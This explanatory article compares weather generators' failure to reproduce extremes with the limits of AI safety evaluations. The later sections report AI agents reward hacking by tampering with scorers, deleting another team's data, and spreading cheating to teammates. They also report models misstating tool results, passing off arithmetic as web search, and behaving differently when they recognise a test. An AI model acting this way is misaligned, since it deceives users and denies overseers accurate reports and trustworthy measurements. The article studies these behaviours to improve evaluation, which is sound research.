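3. It draws the temperature from a distribution whose average differs between wet and dry days. Part of the previous day's departure from average carries over, so warm days tend to follow warm days.

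Here is a short run with made-up numbers. The chance of rain is 0.2 after a dry day and 0.6 after a wet one. Rainfall on wet days follows a gamma distribution with a shape of 0.7 and a scale of 8 mm, so it averages 5.6 mm. Maximum temperature averages 26°C on dry days and 22°C on wet ones, with a standard deviation of 3°C. Each day's departure from its average, in standard deviations, is 0.6 times the previous day's plus 0.8 times a new random draw from a standard normal distribution. The day before the run was dry, and its maximum temperature was exactly average.

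| Day | Chance of rain | Random number | Rain | Fresh draw | Departure | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | none | +0.5 | +0.40 | 27.2°C |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 3 mm | −0.3 | 0.00 | 22.0°C |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 12 mm | −1.0 | −0.80 | 19.6°C |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.77 | none | +0.9 | +0.24 | 26.7°C |

A day is wet when its random number is below the chance of rain. That chance is higher after a wet day, so the generator produces wet spells. The 0.41 on day 3 would have meant a dry day if day 2 had been dry.

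### A tail that is too light

The gamma distribution has no upper limit, so this generator can exceed the record, but it does so too seldom, as with the July rain at Fort Collins. Furrer and Katz show the misfit with a quantile-quantile plot, which compares recorded amounts with the amounts a fitted distribution predicts at the same rank. Suppose the record contains 1,000 wet days. The gamma distribution above puts the largest of 1,000 amounts at about 48 mm. If the largest recorded amount is 90 mm, the plot has a point at 48 on the model's axis and 90 on the record's. The second-largest amounts give the next point, and each lower rank gives another. If the distribution fits, all the points lie near a straight diagonal. At Fort Collins, the points for the heaviest rain depart from that line.

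Furrer and Katz's remedy is a hybrid distribution. It keeps the gamma distribution up to a threshold *u* and continues with a generalised Pareto tail:

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & x \le u \\ [1 - F(u)]\,g(x) & x > u \end{cases} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sigma = \frac{1 - F(u)}{f(u)}$$

Here *f* and *F* are the density and cumulative distribution of the gamma, and *g* is the density of the generalised Pareto. The engineer estimates the tail's shape ξ from the heavy rain alone. The formula for the scale σ then makes the two pieces meet without a jump.

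For Fort Collins in July, Furrer and Katz used a threshold of 15 mm and a shape of 0.29. With those values and the made-up gamma distribution, 8.8% of wet days exceed the threshold and σ is 7.2 mm. The chance that a wet day brings more than 60 mm rises from about 1 in 4,400 to 1 in 410. With 30 wet days each summer, such a day would come about once in 14 years instead of once in 150.

Furrer and Katz simulated 500 centuries of Fort Collins weather with both the gamma and the hybrid distribution. The hybrid's 50-year return levels for summer rain were clearly closer to the record than the gamma's, though still imperfect. For July alone, even the hybrid's highest amounts fell well short of the recorded ones. At Pergamino, where the tail is lighter, the hybrid made little difference.

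The gamma distribution still determines how many days exceed the threshold, so if the threshold is so high that the gamma already fits badly there, the hybrid's tail has the right shape but contains too few days. The hybrid also does not improve the simulation of temperature, and Furrer and Katz note that existing generators do not always produce realistic heat waves or cold spells.

Wessel and Chandler (2026), in *Improving multisite precipitation generators based on generalised linear models*, argue that adding a separate tail distribution does not fix the underlying problem. The standard models they examine set the standard deviation of wet-day rainfall to a fixed multiple of its mean, which is convenient but has no physical justification. They kept the gamma distribution but let its spread, as well as its mean, vary with the season and the state of the atmosphere. This made the simulated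 extremes more realistic for 51 rain gauges in southern England, but it may not be enough where the tail is as heavy as at Fort Collins. They also found that rounding the data to the nearest 0.5 mm, a routine cleaning step, can noticeably change the simulated extremes.

Some engineers resample the record instead of fitting distributions. They draw each day at random from the recorded days that followed similar weather, which keeps temperature and rain in realistic combinations. But if the two wettest days on record had 90 mm and 70 mm, no resampled day can have 80 mm or 91 mm. Adding random noise fills the gap between 70 and 90 mm, but Furrer and Katz see no principled way to go above the maximum. Resampling can still produce a three-day total higher than any in the record by placing very wet days next to each other.

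### Years that are too alike

Real monthly and seasonal totals also vary more from year to year than those generated by Richardson's method, a problem known as overdispersion.

In the made-up climate, a 90-day summer averages 168 mm of rain. Suppose that a slow influence, such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, makes each wet day 30% heavier in half of all summers and 30% lighter in the rest. Summer totals then have a standard deviation of about 75 mm. A generator fitted to all the wet days together gets the average right, but it mixes heavy and light days in every summer, and they partly cancel out. Its standard deviation is about 55 mm, so its variance is little more than half the real variance. It therefore produces too few very dry and very wet summers, even though its mix of daily amounts is right.

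El Niño is one such influence. Furrer and Katz's preferred model of heavy rain at Pergamino included an El Niño index, and the extremes were higher during El Niño events. An engineer can add an index like this to a generator, but only for influences that someone has identified and measured.

Both errors also affect simulated floods. *Evaluating stochastic weather generators for simulating hydrological extremes* (Johnson, Jiang and Stephens, 2025) used three generators to produce long rainfall series for 153 Australian river catchments and fed the series into two models of river flow. WGEN, a 1984 version of Richardson's generator, consistently underestimated the variance of rainfall and the rainfall on the wettest day of the year, so the simulated extreme flows were much too low. A generator that models variation on several time scales simulated each year's highest flow better. But all three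 had difficulty reproducing variation within a month and from year to year, and the simulated floods remained substantially biased.

### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Learned weather models replace these formulas with a neural network trained on decades of past weather. Nobody can tell by inspecting the network how far its tail extends, so researchers use a withheld-extreme test. They remove the most extreme known events from the training data and check whether the model can still produce or predict them.

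Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. A cyclone is stronger the lower the air pressure at its centre. They prepared five training sets from the weather of 1979 to 2015:

- the full record
- the record without the 25% of samples in which pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above
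- a record of the same reduced size, thinned at random but with every strong cyclone kept
- the record without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

They trained five models on each set, 25 in all, and used them to forecast 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class. In the data, the pressure in these storms fell below 970 hPa.

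The models trained on the full record and those trained on the randomly thinned one forecast the storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The models trained without strong cyclones rarely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a cyclone stronger than any in their training data, they predicted it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every one of their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, while nearly all the forecasts from the full-record models reached Category 5. The randomly thinned set was as small as the set without strong cyclones, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failure.

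This problem did not show up in standard accuracy scores. The models trained with and without strong cyclones did about equally well on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones.

The models trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better there. They forecast that all the test storms in that ocean would intensify, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. The networks had apparently carried over what they learned from equally strong storms of the same physical kind in other oceans. Intense storms outside the tropics did not help, even though all the training sets included them and they reach equally low pressures. Those storms draw their energy from a different process.

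### A generator that had never seen Harvey

A test of the rainfall generator StormGen had a more encouraging result. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues built StormGen from hourly rainfall over southeast Texas between 2015 and 2024 (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, 2026). It takes the first six hours of a storm and a description of the storm wanted, such as its length and peak rainfall. A neural network generates a first version of the remaining hours, and a diffusion model, the type used in AI image generators, adds realistic variation to all of them at once.

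For the withheld-extreme test, Tsao and colleagues set a boundary for extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall and removed all 96 storm windows beyond it from training. These included Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm from its opening rainfall and a general instruction, based on the training data, to produce an extreme storm. It received no information about the real storm's length or intensity. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. This share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

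For Harvey, StormGen started from a single hour of rain near landfall and produced 64 continuations lasting 32 to 96 hours. Like the real storm, they brought rain in repeated bursts. Over two watersheds north of downtown Houston, the median continuation delivered 268 mm in the first 24 hours, compared with a reference figure of 168 mm, and one in ten exceeded about 460 mm. StormGen could therefore produce a storm as severe as Harvey, but its median rainfall was 60% too high.

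StormGen tends to make storms longer and wetter than real ones, so it would produce plenty of extreme storms even if it had not learned how they form. Tsao and colleagues therefore advise using its output as scenarios for stress tests, and calibrating it before estimating return levels. They also report that adding scenarios to a short catalogue of storms helps it cover more kinds of flood. This is weak evidence for StormGen, because the added scenarios were altered copies of real rainfall patterns, used in place of its output. The paper also gives two different figures for the gain, from 60% to 76% in one place and from 72.4% to 96.6% in another.

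StormGen's results differ from FourCastNet's partly because different storms were withheld from training. StormGen's training data excluded storms that were extreme in both duration and intensity, but it could still contain long storms with moderate peaks and short storms with intense peaks, so the model had to combine long duration with high intensity. FourCastNet had to produce a tropical cyclone more extreme on a single measure, central pressure, than any in its training data.

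The tasks differed too. FourCastNet had to predict how particular storms would develop, with no indication that they would be unusual, while StormGen was instructed to make each storm extreme and had 32 attempts at it. Sun and colleagues also trained comparison models with the strong cyclones included. Tsao and colleagues report no such comparison, so nobody can tell how much StormGen lost by training without its 96 storms. The two results are compatible, because a learned model may recombine the events in its training data quite well and still be unable to produce stronger ones.

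### Can AI models forecast records?

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about AI forecasts of record-breaking weather: *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026). Both compared AI models with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere.

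| | Zhang and colleagues | Wessel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model | HRES, a single detailed run | IFS ensemble, 50 runs |
| AI models | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, one forecast each | WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, 56 and 64 forecasts each |
| Records | Heat, cold and wind, 2018 and 2020 | Heat, 2022 |
| Main scores | Error on the records that occurred; precision and recall | Accuracy of the forecast probabilities on all days; share of records above every forecast |
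| Better on records | Physics | AI |

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the AI models beat HRES on ordinary temperatures and all of them beat it on wind. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

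Wessel and colleagues attribute much of this to the type of forecast. The AI models in the earlier study learned by minimising squared error, which pushes a model to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the record is 41°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40°C, so the model predicts no record even though there is a 50% chance of one. A single run of a physical model follows one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes show 42°C.

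The result reversed when both sides used probabilistic models. In forecasting three days ahead whether a heat record would occur, WeatherNext2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

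The ranking also depends on the choice of score. Scoring only the days on which a record occurred favours a model that forecasts records too often, because its false alarms fall on days that are not scored. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma, and also measured precision (the share of forecast records that occurred) and recall (the share of actual records that were forecast). HRES still scored better. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that AI models generally rank higher when false alarms are penalised more than misses. It concludes that the AI and physics-based forecasts contain similar information and differ mainly in calibration (how well the forecasts match what happens on average). *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a method designed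 to treat both kinds of model fairly to compare how informative their forecasts are. The AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, outperform the physics-based model in most settings, and the ranking changes little at record-breaking thresholds.

For heat, the later study is the better guide because it compares like with like, but the AI models' lead is less secure than the headline figures suggest. A simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble cut its share of missed records to 9–16%, as low as the AI models' share, although the AI models still had better Brier scores. The result also depends on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth. The two that Wessel and colleagues used contained about 620,000 and 800,000 heat records for 2022, with only 317,000 in common, and the AI models' lead was inconsistent on the smaller set. Against readings from 5,778 weather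 stations, the AI models were ahead again, but about half of the station records were still hotter than every AI forecast.

Results for other kinds of weather are mixed. *Beyond the record* (2026) finds that probabilistic AI systems outperform leading physics-based ones for most of the variables and forecast ranges it examines, even when conditions exceed local records. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, forecast the position of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference.

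These results do not contradict the FourCastNet experiment. Both studies of records define a record as the highest value since 1979 for one small area in one calendar month. Record April heat in Paris might be ordinary in July, or in Seville, so the training data probably include similar heat. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, removed strong cyclones across the entire tropics from the training data, and their models performed much better when examples from another ocean remained. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation.

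### New storms from old data

A generator is most useful for producing new combinations of familiar parts. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to calculate how small changes to the initial conditions would alter the course of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. After small adjustments, the simulated Fiona turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did before it struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell to more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They found similar alternatives for four other hurricanes. The method shows that such a storm is plausible, but not how likely it is.

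New arrangements of rain can change the size of a flood even when the total rainfall stays the same. Tsao and colleagues scaled 39 real rainfall patterns to 429 mm in 24 hours over the two Houston watersheds and simulated the floods. The middle 80% of peak flows ranged from about 4,100 to 10,100 cubic metres a second. The standard design storm, which spreads the rain evenly over the area, gave about 4,600, so testing only that storm would miss floods twice as large.

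A generator can also produce longer wet or dry spells than the record contains. In the made-up climate, the chance that 30 more dry days follow a given dry day is 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800. A short record could easily lack such a drought, while 10,000 simulated years would contain many. But the 1 in 800 figure comes from assuming that only yesterday's weather matters, and Wessel and Chandler list the length of wet and dry spells among the known weaknesses of Richardson's generator. The simulated drought is still a fair test for a reservoir, even though its calculated probability may be badly wrong.

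More simulation does not correct such an error. In one benchmark, Tsao and colleagues generated 100 series of 1,000 years by moving real storms to new locations. They used 366 storms from 18 years of data, so the 100,000 simulated years contain no further evidence about the climate. If the 18 years happened to be quiet, the simulated ones will be too. Houston's official rainfall estimates show how much one missing storm can matter. When the US weather agency NOAA updated them in 2018 with data that included Harvey, the estimate for a 100-year, 24-hour storm rose by more than 3 inches (76 mm).

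The weather evidence is only suggestive for test prompts written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues cite language models among the systems that have trouble generalising beyond their training data. Sun and colleagues point out that generative models trained repeatedly on their own output can collapse, producing less and less varied results. Neither point comes from an experiment on writing safety tests, but both give developers a reason to check whether a prompt-writing model can produce a kind of dangerous conversation absent from its examples before they count its prompts as coverage of the tail.

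## What do AI safety test suites sample from?

A typical weather year leaves out extremes because its makers choose ordinary months. Most AI safety suites have the opposite bias because their developers deliberately choose difficult cases. We therefore can't use such a suite to estimate how often difficult cases arise, just as we can't estimate the frequency of heat waves from a collection of them.

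What a failure rate means therefore depends on where the cases came from. Suppose a model fails 5% of the tests in a suite.

| Source of the cases | What the 5% describes |
|---|---|
| A fixed, published list of prompts | This list |
| Scenarios written by people or by models | The situations the writers thought of |
| Real prompts that once caused failures | Cases that were hard for earlier models |
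| A uniform sample of real use | Use in general, if the replay is faithful and traffic stays the same |

Only a uniform sample gives a direct estimate of how often the model will fail in deployment.

### Fixed lists of known dangers

A fixed benchmark is a set of prompts and a scoring rule that researchers reuse to compare models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) test only dangers defined in advance, such as known jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of a known danger, for instance by automatically varying the prompts. Only two look for kinds of failure nobody had anticipated.

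Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) document their own blind spots. For 166 benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail, so a reader can't tell from a typical score whether the failures were insults or instructions for making a weapon. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and Yu and colleagues found a principled reason for the levels in 14 of those.

Yu and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers by the share of real queries that contain such requests. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and the public WildChat conversations. The model answered 2.2% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts, and 0.05% of WildChat queries concerned self-harm:

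$$0.022 \times 0.0005 \approx 0.000011$$

That is about one query in 90,000. For hateful content, the model answered 4.9% of the prompts, and the topic made up 0.14% of queries. This gives about one query in 15,000. The benchmark scores differ by a factor of two and the estimated exposures by a factor of six.

The calculation corrects for how common each topic is, but it assumes that the benchmark's prompts on a topic are as hard as those from real users. If the benchmark contains blunt requests for methods of self-harm while real users hint at their intentions over twenty messages, the estimate could be much too high or much too low.

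Some benchmarks ask a model what it would do in a hypothetical situation instead of observing what it does. In one, the model is a babysitter and chooses between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that such answers are unlikely to represent what an agent built on the same model would do. A questionnaire might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow, point out that it could copy itself, and ask whether it would. A working agent would find the news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, without a list of options. They call their evidence preliminary, but a high questionnaire score is weak evidence about an agent until someone shows that the answers predict its behaviour.

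### Scenarios with a temptation built in

Other suites put an agent to work in a mock environment and record what it does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests for reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by cheating instead of doing the task. It gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts left open, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that scores the work.

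People write many of these scenarios by hand, but language models can write them too. With Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, a researcher describes a behaviour, and language models invent situations that might bring it out, play them through and score the results. This produces many more scenarios than a person could write, but the measured rate of the behaviour still depends on the researcher's instructions. Asking for stronger temptations will probably raise it.

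The most prominent recent suite of this kind belongs to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using.

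OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but sampling error could not explain the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every model had the same opportunities to cheat, so the benchmark compares them fairly.

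The suite's score is a plain average over its 25 scenarios, so it does not estimate how often models cheat in real work, which has a different mix of situations. Suppose a hypothetical model A cheats in 40% of runs in two of the scenarios and never in the other 23, which averages 3.2%, while model B cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The suite would rank A as slightly safer. If situations like those two made up half of a company's jobs, A would cheat in 20% of jobs, five times as often as B. If they made up one job in 1,000, A would cheat in 0.04%, a hundredth as often as B. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which keeps the comparison between models fair but prevents outsiders from reweighting the scenarios to match their own work.

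Small changes to a scenario can matter as much as the choice of scenarios. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with the ordinary instructions and 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more when warned. Each rate applies only to one way of giving instructions, so a developer would have to know how users phrase theirs to choose between them.

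Agents also behave differently in groups. In experiments on about 20,000 agents, Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing one agent at a time could therefore underestimate how often a model will cheat when it is used in teams of agents.

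### Prompts that caught earlier models

OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, report results on Challenging Prompts. These are real user prompts that OpenAI selected because earlier models misbehaved on them. They have the wording and context of real use, which invented prompts often lack, but they are not a representative sample of it.

Williams and colleagues, who developed deployment simulation at OpenAI, published both the results on these prompts and the rates later measured in use. The table compares the two for GPT-5.4. "Replies" are single assistant turns across all topics, as labelled by an automated grader.

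| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use | First rate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

A developer cannot divide the test results by a standard factor to get the real rates, because the ratio between the two varies twentyfold even among the first four categories. The test results also rank the categories in the wrong order, since sexual content was the most common of the five failures in real use but only the third most common on the test.

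In the extremism row, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 0.0% on the difficult prompts, but their rates in use were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. A developer watching only the test would have missed the more than fortyfold rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Past failures are good for checking that a known weakness has not come back, but a new model may have weaknesses that its predecessors did not.

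Public attack competitions are another way to collect difficult cases. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards in its competitions, and that 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. This rate applies to volunteers competing for prizes, not to ordinary users who never try to break the model, and a determined criminal might succeed more or less often.

### Replaying a sample of real use

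Deployment simulation is the nearest AI counterpart to a typical year, since both aim to represent ordinary conditions. But the makers of a typical year reject unusual months, whereas a uniform sample of conversations keeps unusual ones in proportion to how often they occur. Such a sample can still miss a rare case by chance.

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
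2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each, and count how often each occurs. That share is the forecast for deployment.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

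Each simulation covers only one reply, so it cannot show a user and the new model gradually leading each other astray. However, in preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of its three predecessors. All came from users who allow OpenAI to learn from their data. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments, conversations from business accounts, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in the user's history. Some people may use Temporary Chats for their most sensitive conversations, so the sample could miss part of the dangerous tail.

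They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as helping with self-harm or encouraging delusions, and the other nine include inventing facts and misstating what a tool returned.

The team preregistered its forecasts for GPT-5.4, filing them and the scoring rules before seeing the results. It filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team later found and corrected two errors, both of which had made its method look better.

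### How good were the forecasts?

The simulation's most favourable result was in predicting the direction of change. Across three releases, 13 rates of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where their measured rate stayed at zero.

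A developer does not know before release which changes will be large. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the difficult prompts 16 times (59%), a smaller advantage than for the large changes alone.

Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

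That naive forecast of no change proved hard to beat. The registered score for a forecast *p*, when *K* of *N* replies contain the misbehaviour, was

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

A lower score means the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. The simulation did better than the naive forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 when testing whether it would be better). Six examples, given in failures per 100,000 replies, show how mixed the results were.

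| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use (forecast of no change) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's estimate was very close for misstated tool results, a rise that a developer relying on the old rate would have missed, since the rate had tripled. The simulation had a smaller error than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in the simulation, which distorts the comparison most where rates stayed about the same.

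The registered score also has a weakness for anyone worried about the tail, because common failures dominate it. The forecast was 3.5 times too low for extremism and 2.5 times too low for invented facts, yet the extremism error added only about a fortieth as much to the score. Williams and colleagues say they care more about proportional errors than errors in absolute frequency, and they use the ratio of forecast to actual rate for most of their comparisons, but no version of the score accounts for severity.

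They also compared the simulation with rates estimated from the difficult prompts. For each category, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' test results to their real rates, and used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories. The comparison gave p = 0.047, but this does not count as confirmation because they corrected the difficult-prompt estimates after the outcomes were known. The fitted lines were also a weak baseline, since each used only three points.

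Even a perfect forecasting method would have had to predict a failure rate that kept changing. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was changing the models' instructions during those weeks.

Williams and colleagues now use the simulation in OpenAI's safety reviews to complement targeted tests and attacks by experts. OpenAI says traditional evaluations are better for rare but severe risks, and when comparing the two methods it limits the simulation to risks above a certain frequency in current traffic. Detecting rarer failures requires much larger samples, or samples deliberately weighted towards dangerous cases.

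### Why the calculator forecast was so wrong

OpenAI calls GPT-5.1's habit of passing off browser arithmetic as a search "calculator hacking". This habit made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour in use. *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (Williams, Raymond and Carroll, 2025) traces it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools.

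The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The rate instead rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

The error could have arisen because the replayed conversations differed from those GPT-5.4 later had, or because the replay conditions differed from those in ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the conversations then matched real use, so any remaining error had to come from the replay. Most of the largest errors persisted, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

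They suspect the error came mainly from generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But a developer relying on the forecast before release could not have told from the number alone that it was wrong.

Replays are even harder for agents that edit files and send network requests. A developer cannot let an untested model act on live systems, since it could cause the harm under study during the test. Developers can also rarely rebuild those systems exactly as they were. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access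 to network services. They then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Even good replays may miss new kinds of failure. The automated search found none in GPT-5.4's real traffic, which supports the prediction that no new kind would occur more than about three times per 100,000 replies. That conclusion assumes the search catches any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. Williams and colleagues have tested this assumption on only one new behaviour, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which was common.

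### A public substitute for private traffic

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested how well public data could replace them by repeating the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats.

Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private traffic, but they still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also lack the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when judging whether the model was being deceptive. Without it, the average error for categories involving deception rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although the difference could be due to chance.

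An outside auditor could use this to notice that one model misbehaves several times as often as another. It is too coarse to detect modest changes, and nobody has checked whether it works for other companies' models or for agents. WildChat is also too old to contain many of the long, tool-heavy tasks people now give AI systems.

### Tests that look like tests

Even a suite with the right mix of situations gives the wrong rate if the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. OpenAI notes that this evaluation awareness has already influenced some alignment evaluations. If a model cheats in 5% of real jobs but in only 1% of jobs it believes are tests, a suite it always recognises as a test will measure a rate of 1%, however many scenarios the suite contains.

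Williams and colleagues had one copy of GPT-5.2 do the work. Another copy read the full record and judged whether it came from real use or an evaluation. The researchers also searched the first copy's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would oversee or score its work.

| | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
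|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The other traditional tests, of coding and question answering, were recognisable 98.9% to 100% of the time. Most were recognisable from obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations mistaken for tests came from people doing school assignments or trying out the model's abilities.

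The 26.8% for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one dataset, about sabotaging safety evaluations. That dataset supplied more than half the cases, and the model mentioned being tested in 43.7% of its cases. In eight of the 15 scheming datasets, the model's reasoning never mentioned a test, yet the second copy recognised more than 99% of the cases in each as tests. A developer who searches only for the model's own remarks could easily conclude that a test is realistic when the model would identify it if asked.

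An automated monitor rated how much metagaming, or thinking about being tested, influenced the model's decisions. The ratings were highest in the tests built to catch a model's worst behaviour, at 50 out of 100 for scheming and 73 for reward hacking, against less than 0.1 in real use. These ratings suggest that the model acted on its knowledge of being tested, which its ability to recognise a test would not prove by itself.

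This comparison was an easier test for the simulated conversations because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. A newer model might notice that the earlier replies do not sound like its own. The forecasts for GPT-5.4, which continued conversations begun by GPT-5.2, provide some evidence against this worry. GPT-5.4 mentioned being in an evaluation in its reasoning 2.7 times per 100,000 replies in the simulation and 2.2 times per 100,000 in real use.

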